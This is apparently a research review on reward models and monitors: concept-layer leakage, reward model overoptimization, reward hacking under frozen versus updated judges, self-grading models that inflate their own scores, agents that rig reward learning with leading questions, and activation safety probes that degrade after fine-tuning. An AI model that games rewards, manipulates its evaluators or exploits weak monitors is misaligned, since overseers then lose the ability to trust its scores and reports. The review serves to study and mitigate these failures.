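In one case, the available bird concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second tree separated them by checking whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. A user can see that this step depends on the probability's exact value, and can stop at the original leaf if that seems unreliable.

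Ragkousis and Parbhoo also applied the method to jointly trained concept layers. On a small task with three digits, the original tree had 15 paths. Leakage extended three of them with the staged concept layer and six with the joint one. On one path, accuracy was 45% with yes-or-no concepts, 58% with the staged layer's probabilities and 81% with the joint layer's. The measured leakage was 0.23 bits for the staged layer and 0.97 bits for the joint one.

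### Accuracy of staged and joint rule learning

Few studies directly compare staged and joint rule learning. Ragkousis and Parbhoo did so on three tasks: recognising digits from measurements such as thickness and slant, naming birds from 45 of the usual 112 concepts, and predicting survival in intensive care from organ-failure scores. They used trees and Entropy-Net, a neural network from which researchers can extract logical rules. The joint models below had a concept weight, λ, of 0.1, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

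| Rule learner | Concept values | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Yes-or-no | 47.2 | 46.5 | 81.7 |
| Tree | Staged, leakage only in marked branches | 49.6 | 47.4 | 82.1 |
| Tree | Staged, leakage anywhere | 48.4 | 55.6 | 83.1 |
| Tree | Joint, leakage only in marked branches | 83.2 | 56.6 | 82.6 |
| Entropy-Net | Staged | 52.3 | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| Entropy-Net | Joint | 98.2 | 72.3 | 83.7 |

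For the joint trees, Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained the concept layer together with a simple linear predictor and fitted the trees afterwards, so this is not a full test of joint rule learning. The trees learned from a fixed concept layer in both cases, and the cases differ in how that layer had been trained. Entropy-Net gives a more direct comparison.

How much staging hurts performance depends mostly on the concept list. In intensive care, the staged Entropy-Net was less than half a percentage point behind the joint one. On digits, it was 46 points behind, but the joint model's lead came largely from leakage. Concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4% under joint training, while answer accuracy rose far above what yes-or-no concepts could support. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo raised λ to 100, the joint Entropy-Net's accuracy on digits dropped to 56.1%, close to the staged result.

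Freezing the concepts also didn't guarantee that the extracted rules described the model. For the staged Entropy-Net, the rules matched the model's predictions 78% of the time on digits, 56% on intensive care data and 47% on birds. A decision tree's rules always match its predictions, because it predicts by following them. On birds, the staged tree with unrestricted leakage was about 10 points less accurate than the staged Entropy-Net, but each of its answers could be traced to an exact rule.

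## Does a frozen reward model keep its meaning during policy training?

A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score throughout policy training. But the policy learns to write new kinds of responses, and a high score on these may no longer mean high quality. Freezing is still useful because the policy can't alter the reward model, and developers can inspect and test a fixed target.

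### The standard sequence

The pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe starts with a language model fine-tuned on written examples of good answers. From annotators' comparisons, developers fit a reward model R by minimising the average of

−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the response that the annotator preferred. If R puts y₁ ahead by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If R puts it behind by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so wrongly ranked pairs have the most influence on training.

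Developers then freeze R and train the policy π to maximise the average of R(x, y) − τ · KL(π, π_ref). This is the objective from the first section, with τ in place of β because β has another use below. In theory, the best policy for this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / τ)

Under this formula, if R scores a response 1 point too high, the response becomes e^(1/τ) times too likely relative to the others. That factor is 2.7 when τ is 1 and 148 when τ is 0.2. The penalty limits the damage from the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them.

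### Measuring the loss of meaning

Asking people to judge quality at every stage of training would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised responses against a frozen proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score. The gold score defines true quality in this experiment, so they could see when the proxy became misleading.

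They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy stays the same, writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the policy's parameters change. The researchers measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

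- **Best-of-n:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means the gain disappears sooner.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. Suppose also that the proxy score rises by 1 point for each unit of d, since the proxy scores in the experiment rose roughly linearly.

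| d | KL | Responses to choose from (n) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4. At that point, the chosen response is no better on average than a random one from the starting policy, although its proxy score is the highest in the table.

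The reinforcement learning curve has a similar shape but falls more slowly. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further for the same gain, so KL distance can't be used to compare how much each method optimises.

One prompt in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that response had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest. The top response's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell to −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, but the averages followed the curves closely. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

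Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, because ordinary noise in the proxy wouldn't reverse the earlier rise.

The decline also occurs without a frozen reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

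### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies kept their meaning for longer. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A smaller β makes the peak higher and later.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 barely did. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

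Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They proved that, in a simplified model where quality follows a bell curve, the gain in true reward satisfies

gain ≤ s √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here, s is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most s√(2 log n). M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data give no information about the quality of the rest.

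The limit rises slowly with data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests that the KL distance grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the distance requires roughly squaring that number.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The fit remained good when noise reversed a third of the labels. However, they only selected or reweighted responses from the starting model, so the rule for setting the KL distance still needs to be tested in real policy training.

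### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Many recent reward models are language models that write a verdict instead of giving a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used such judges to train policies to write stories. A frozen judge compared pairs of stories from the current policy, and the policy trained on the judge's verdicts. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, measured the results.

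On pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating. Similarly, a version of one reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Developers who freeze the version with the best test accuracy may therefore not get the best training target.

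The advantage of verdict-only judges is uncertain, though, because the gold judge was also verdict-only and came from the same model family. A different judge preferred the stories from policies trained by verdict-only judges in just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated stories from a policy trained this way began with the same line. The gold judge is also a frozen reward model, and its ratings may have lost some of their meaning on these unusual stories.

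Other results support or complicate the earlier findings:

- **Judge size:** Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion verdict-only judge with a 14-billion one raised the peak rating from 1488 to 1719.
- **Policy size:** Gao and colleagues had found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance. Under the reasoning judges, a 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320 and an 8-billion one at about step 130. Steps and KL distance are different measures, so these results don't directly conflict, but a larger policy may need to stop earlier.
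- **KL penalty:** In the 2022 experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Raychev and colleagues got their best gold ratings with the weakest penalty they tried, but those runs may have ended before the decline that the penalty is meant to prevent.

### What freezing does secure

Freezing the reward model lets developers rescore old responses, test it on new cases and repeat a training run with the same target. The policy can then raise its reward only by changing its responses. If the reward model is a judge that writes its reasoning, freezing fixes the probability of each verdict, but the judge can still give different verdicts when it runs again on the same pair of responses.

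A fixed target also makes reward hacking easier to detect. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies using rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt. A weaker, frozen judge marked which criteria each response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the same policy on separate test questions.

On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it can't explain why one curve rose while the other fell. If the training judge had also been changing, either the judge or the policy could have caused the gap.

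Keeping the reward model also spares auditors from guessing what the policy was trained to do. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a reward function by comparing responses from before and after policy training. The reconstructed function's scores correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher. They then broke the reconstructed reward into features and looked for those unusually active in known examples of reward hacking. These features identified hacked responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. But different reward functions can produce the same policy, so a reconstruction is weaker evidence than the original reward model.

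### Reward models built on named attributes

A frozen reward model is easier to inspect if it scores named attributes first and then combines the scores. Such a model is a kind of concept bottleneck model, with the attribute scoring as the upstream component and the weighting as the downstream one.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model called ArmoRM, which was trained in two stages. The researchers first fitted a linear layer on top of a frozen language model to predict ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then froze that layer and trained a gating network on human preferences. The gating network takes the prompt as input and gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It can give more weight to safety for a risky question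 and to helpfulness for a maths question. The gating network doesn't receive the response, so the response can affect the reward only through its attribute scores.

This staged design didn't reduce accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank pairs of responses. The ordinary reward model whose language model ArmoRM reused scored 83.6, but ArmoRM also learned from the attribute ratings.

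The attributes were not pure, however. Most of their scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted part of the verbosity score from each one:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

ArmoRM sets each λᵢ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correlation may not stay at zero once a policy starts writing different responses. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, treats ArmoRM's average weighting as only an approximation because the real weights change with the prompt.

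Other designs freeze less. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features from a large set. Zhang and colleagues froze its encoder and learned one weight per feature, but they also trained the language model layers that feed the encoder, so a feature could change its meaning during reward training. They reduced this problem by having another language model name the features afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) trains the concepts and the reward jointly, which lets errors in predicted preferences reshape the concepts.

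### Do the attributes stay readable under optimisation?

Reward models built from named attributes can stay reliable under mild optimisation. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to score 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and then learned how to weight them. When they chose the best of up to 256 responses, the gap between the proxy and gold scores was smaller than with a standard reward model. This may be partly because preference training could adjust only about 14 weights, which limited how much noise it could fit. But choosing from 256 responses corresponds to a KL distance of only about 4.5, so the test provides little evidence about long policy training.

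Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) put rubrics to a harder test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using three stronger judges to check each criterion during training. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three stronger judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
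|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the criteria's names stayed readable but their scores became less reliable. The most common error was accepting a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. For example, a judge might give full credit for "names the drug and its main risk" to a response that names only the drug. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

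Even correct attribute scores can stop reflecting overall quality. In the medical run with the strong judge, three models judging with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the responses without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

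The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. This resembles the problem of incomplete concept lists, but here training moves the policy towards whatever the list leaves out. Learned weights may not solve this, because ordinary responses contain too few of these faults for a model to learn how much to penalise them.

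Yang and colleagues tried to make the target less predictable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the same shortcut wouldn't earn a reward every time. On science questions, ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria counted.

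## Is it better to update the reward model along with the policy?

Updating the reward model helps when its new labels come from a source that the policy can't affect, such as a known answer or the true score of a game. If the policy can affect the labels, it may get more reward by influencing them than by doing the task well.

Researchers often call such schemes joint training, although the two models usually train in turn. The policy trains on the current reward model's scores, and then the reward model trains on its own labels. Keeping the two objectives separate avoids the uniform rise in scores that makes simple joint training useless here.

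### Labelling the policy's latest behaviour

In an early comparison using nine Atari games, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*) trained a reward model on an annotator's choices between clips of play, each less than two seconds long. In most runs, the annotator was simulated and chose the clip with the higher game score. The policy trained for a while, the annotator chose between clips of its latest play, and the reward model then trained on all the choices so far.

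The researchers then took the reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new policy from scratch. The new policies never did significantly better than the original ones, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse: the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. A plausible reason is that the reward model had learned about the original policy's mistakes, and the new policy made different ones.

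Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When the reward model was updated along with the policy, any new way of exploiting it soon appeared in the clips shown to the annotator, who could mark that behavior as worse.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that a frozen reward model was enough when the early data already captured the true reward, but that otherwise the policy hacked the reward and its performance collapsed.

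### Updating at every training step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that solve maths problems with known answers. Its reward model reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and scores how likely the response is to be correct. A separate rule-based checker, Math-Verify, extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the reference.

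The checker is strict. In a test with 549 correct and 549 incorrect responses, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. Its precision was 96%, but its recall was only 63% because it rejected many correct answers in unusual formats.

Each training step in Cooper works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy trains to make responses with above-average scores more likely, under a KL penalty.
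3. Cooper randomly picks one response that the checker accepts. This is the positive example.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that response so that its reasoning leads to a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong. This is the negative example.
5. The reward model trains to score the positive example above the negative one, with the usual loss for comparisons.

If Cooper can't build a valid pair for a question, it skips the reward model's update for that question.

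This design suits the checker's strengths. Cooper needs only one correct response per question, so missing some of the others does little harm. In the test, 204 of the 738 responses the checker rejected (28%) were correct, so treating every rejected response as a negative example would have given the reward model many false labels to train on.

The table gives results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

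| Reward used in training | MATH500 | Average of five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63% | 54.57% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.55% | 57.48% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70% | 29.17% |
| Updated reward model | 58.05% | 58.02% |

The averages are calculated from the five individual scores. The paper gives an average of 38.91% for the frozen run, which doesn't match those scores. It also describes a smaller fall on MATH500 in its training curves, from 58% to below 52%, starting around step 120. By either measure, the policy trained with the frozen reward model ended up worse than the starting model, while its training reward rose to nearly 1.0. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed around 0.5.

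Updating clearly kept the learned reward from failing, but the gain over the checker alone was only 0.54 points, and 0.50 points on a second policy with 1 billion parameters. For problems with known answers, developers could get most of the benefit from the checker without maintaining a reward model. Tasks without known answers need a learned reward more, but they lack the checker that Cooper's updates relied on.

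Hong and colleagues also tested the reward model on a fixed benchmark during training. Its accuracy stayed around 89.7%, compared with 89.4% before the updates. Benchmark accuracy therefore barely differed between a reward model that the policy could hack and one that it couldn't.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes retraining the whole reward model at every iteration as computationally prohibitive. It takes less compute to collect labels in rounds, training a new reward model and then the policy in each round.

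*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds. In each, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better response. A much smaller reward model trained on these choices, and the policy then trained against it.

In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy reached a KL distance of about 200 from its starting version. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

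Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. It gave the final reward model about 4,000 comparisons, while the alternatives used only 1,000, so part of its advantage came from quantity. Recent labels also helped. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons was much harder to overoptimise than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one, although combining them helped more when the reward models were larger.

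A better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier one, so the policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had made their responses less varied, which left fewer good alternatives for the new reward model to reinforce. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

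Ideally, the rounds would settle down. Wolf and colleagues borrow a definition from work on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model with parameters φ* is performatively stable if

φ* = argmin over φ of E[loss(φ)], on responses from the policy trained against φ*

A reward model is stable if retraining it on responses from the policy trained against it would give the same reward model again. Repeated retraining provably reaches a stable reward model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Policy training generally violates this condition, so the proof doesn't apply. Stability also wouldn't guarantee honesty, since a stable reward model could fit labels that are consistently wrong.

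Frequent updates can be unstable in practice too. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy on new preference choices. It reports that earlier methods of this kind "tank" after some number of batches. A small change to the policy's update rule avoided the problem.

### How a policy can steer what the reward model learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the main objection to updating, based on an analysis of agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. If an agent's actions affect what it learns, it can do better by steering the learning process towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

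Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether its user wants a summary or a full report, and both are equally likely. A summary earns 10 if the learned goal is "summary", and a report earns 2 if the learned goal is "report". The wrong document earns 0.

| What the assistant does | Measured reward | True value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a neutral question and follows the answer | ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 | 6 |
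| Asks a leading question that always gets the answer "summary" | 10 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |

The leading question raises the measured reward by 4 and lowers the true value by 1. The assistant would ask it even if asking lowered the reward by 3 points under both goals, because the measured reward would then be 7, still higher than without the question. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because the agent accepts a loss under every goal it might have.

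They define two levels of protection. A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the policy does:

Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h] does not depend on π

Here h is a full record of the policy's actions and observations, R is the reward function it finally learns, and the sum is over all possible records. The condition must also hold from any point partway through the process. The assistant's process fails this condition because a neutral question gives an even mixture of the two reward functions, while the leading question always gives the one for summaries.

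Even an unriggable process can go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should be rewarded for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The chance that the reward favours white is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

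The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The policy's actions can reveal evidence about μ, but they can't change which reward function goes with which facts. We could make the assistant's process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as the answer the user would have given to a neutral question. The leading question then reveals nothing, so after asking it, the assistant's best option is to write a summary and be right half the time, for an average reward of 5. The neutral question gives 6, so honest learning now gives a higher reward.

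Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in a small grid world, where an agent could ask a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent with the riggable process avoided asking, because the answer would have ruled out the larger reward. It went straight for the banker's reward, expecting to score 4.9, but scored −0.1 by the correct goal. An agent whose goal was set by what the mother would have answered under a fixed default behaviour scored 0.9.

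These results assume an agent that plans across the whole learning process and receives its reward from the final reward function. Cooper's policy trains on the current reward model's scores, and its objective doesn't account for how its responses will change later versions of that model. This removes the direct incentive to steer those changes, but the policy still influences them because it determines which responses are available as training examples. Longer-term objectives could also bring the incentive back.

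Some designs give the policy a more direct way to influence its score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's hidden activations into the reward model, which keeps the reward model aligned with the policy without the compute needed for full retraining. But policy training can change those activations, so the score may become easier to manipulate, as with a probe whose output is used as a training target.

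### When one model acts and judges

In the extreme case, the policy sets its own reward. Africa and Ting (*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, 2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to complete a task and then grade their answers from 0 to 1. In one setup, the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure.

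On summarisation, the 8-billion-parameter model that set its own reward soon received about 0.95, while its actual score was about 0.05. With an outside reward, the actual score was about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded the actual scores by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't affect it. Removing the incentive to inflate grades therefore helped a lot, but the grades were still too high to be good labels.

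Training a model on its own judgements can work well for a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) set the reward to the probability that a model answered "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". On grade-school maths, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost matching a policy trained on the true answers. Results were similar whether the judge was the current model or a frozen copy of the starting one. The current model's weights changed during training, but it received no independent labels to correct its judgements.

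With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy's solutions filled with empty assurances, such as the claim that the answer was "the only logical conclusion". Adding three frozen judges from other model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar problem after two rounds. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school maths problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When the same training used the true answers as the reward, its acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points.

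Freezing the judge would not have exposed the problem. On a subset of the questions, a frozen copy of the starting model accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training than before.

A simple formula limits the damage. If a is the policy's accuracy, F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

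acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)F − aM ≤ 1 − a

At 20% accuracy, the judge can overstate performance by up to 80 points. When the policy could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. Self-judging is therefore least trustworthy on hard tasks, where independent labels also tend to be scarce. A low limit on overstatement may not last, because the limit rises if accuracy falls, as accuracy did in Rentschler and Roberts's long runs.

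### What makes a label independent

Zhou's most useful result is about how the judge reaches its verdict. The table compares several methods on wrong answers from the trained policy. Some rows cover 1,319 questions, and others cover a subset of 128.

| How the judge decides | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Reads the answer and judges it | 91% |
| Reads the answer, with instructions to recompute it | 72% |
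| Judges from three model families must all accept it | 55% |
| Writes down its own answer first, then compares | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0% |

In every row except the third, the judge was the same 4-billion-parameter model. The large improvement came from making it commit to an answer before using the policy's, so that its verdict depended on the problem and not on how convincing the response looked. With the last method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Keeping the judge independent of the policy's answer therefore mattered more than giving it separate weights.

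The method works only if the judge can solve the task and answers are easy to compare. On programming problems, committing to their own solutions first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Open-ended tasks such as essays have no single answer to commit to, so Zhou leaves them to future work.

A small amount of outside information can also help. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable during long training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. A policy that relied on empty assurances would have lost reward on those problems, and the policy apparently did not learn to behave differently on the rest. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar remedy for a policy that learned to insert praise for its own output. A rule-based check, which praise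 could not affect, supplied part of the reward.

One experiment supports letting a judge improve along with the policy. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions using a search tool. A judge that shared the policy's weights led to higher accuracy than a frozen judge or a rule that looked for the exact reference answer. This may be because the judge also became better at searching, which gave it evidence from outside the policy's answer.

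In Sun and colleagues' full system, the same model also wrote the training questions. When they stopped updating the judge, the question writer learned to exploit the judge's blind spots, and the policy stopped improving. Continuing to update the judge reduced the problem, and adding a small amount of real verification data late in training raised performance further.

Human labels are not automatically independent. Zhou cites Wen et al. (2025), who show that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead their evaluators. If annotators reward a persuasive wrong answer, more of their labels will strengthen the error. Giving annotators reference answers, or asking them to solve the problem before they read the response, should make their labels harder to influence, for the same reason that committing to an answer first helped the model judge.

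Independent labels must also cover the policy's current behavior. The annotator in the Atari experiments compared clips of the policy's latest play, so any new exploit could become a negative example. Cooper makes its negative examples by rewriting correct solutions, so a response that fools the reward model never directly becomes a negative example. Updating the reward model this way was enough to prevent a collapse in Cooper's experiments, but it might not correct an exploit that looks nothing like a worked solution.

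## Does a probe fitted before fine-tuning still work afterwards?

A frozen probe often ranks examples almost as well after fine-tuning as before, although some probes lose much of their accuracy. An alarm threshold set before fine-tuning is less reliable, because it can fail even when the ranking barely changes. These results come from fine-tuning for purposes such as instruction following, not from training that uses the probe's score as a target.

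### How a probe can survive a rotation

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations x, with learned weights w and an offset b:

s = w · x + b

The probe flags an example if its score s is above a threshold. The score depends only on how far x extends in the direction of w, so fine-tuning can move x any distance at right angles to w without changing s.

Suppose w points east on a map. Unsafe prompts cluster around a point 1 unit east of the boundary, and safe prompts around a point 1 unit west of it. Fine-tuning then rotates the line between the two centres by 30°. The centres end up 0.87 units east and west of the boundary, and one has moved half a unit north and the other half a unit south. Both are still on the correct side, so the old boundary still works, but the gap the probe measures has shrunk by 13%.

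If both clusters are equally wide bell curves in every direction, then

AUROC = Φ(d cos θ / √2)

where d is the gap between the centres in standard deviations, θ is the angle of rotation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would drop to 0.87 after a 30° rotation and to 0.74 after a 60° one. At 90° it would be guessing.

### Four base models and their successors

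*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured both the rotation and the loss, using four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each. One successor was distilled, which here means fine-tuned on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The other was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model.

The probes learned to separate unsafe from safe prompts on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which both classes contain alarming words. For example, asking how to kill a Python process is safe, but asking how to kill a person is not. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the successors and tested it on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The rotation is the angle between the base model's and the successor's "safety direction", which runs from the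 average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| | Distilled successors | Instruction-tuned successors |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the safety direction | 30.5° to 35.1° | 17.1° to 33.6° |
| Change in AUROC on XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUROC on OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The probes started with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, so the simple formula predicts larger losses than these. The losses were smaller partly because the successors separated the two classes slightly better than the base models did. Some of the rotation may also have been at right angles to the probe's weights, which don't point exactly along the safety direction. Training a new probe on each successor would have raised the XSTest AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.033.

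The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts, and the direction separating long prompts from short ones rotated even more. Rotation of this size therefore seems to be an ordinary by-product of distillation.

Tsatsos also tested models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to those of the originals, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main results because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

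A probe's flaws can also carry over to a new model. On OR-Bench, probes fitted on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful when applied to those models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. Their AUROCs on the base models were 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the text. The probes evidently responded partly to the appearance of harm, and they still did after fine-tuning.

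### When the ranking gets worse

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many more failures. Duan trained probes for four properties on two instruction-tuned models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits; LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights; and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

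| Update | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Tests in which AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

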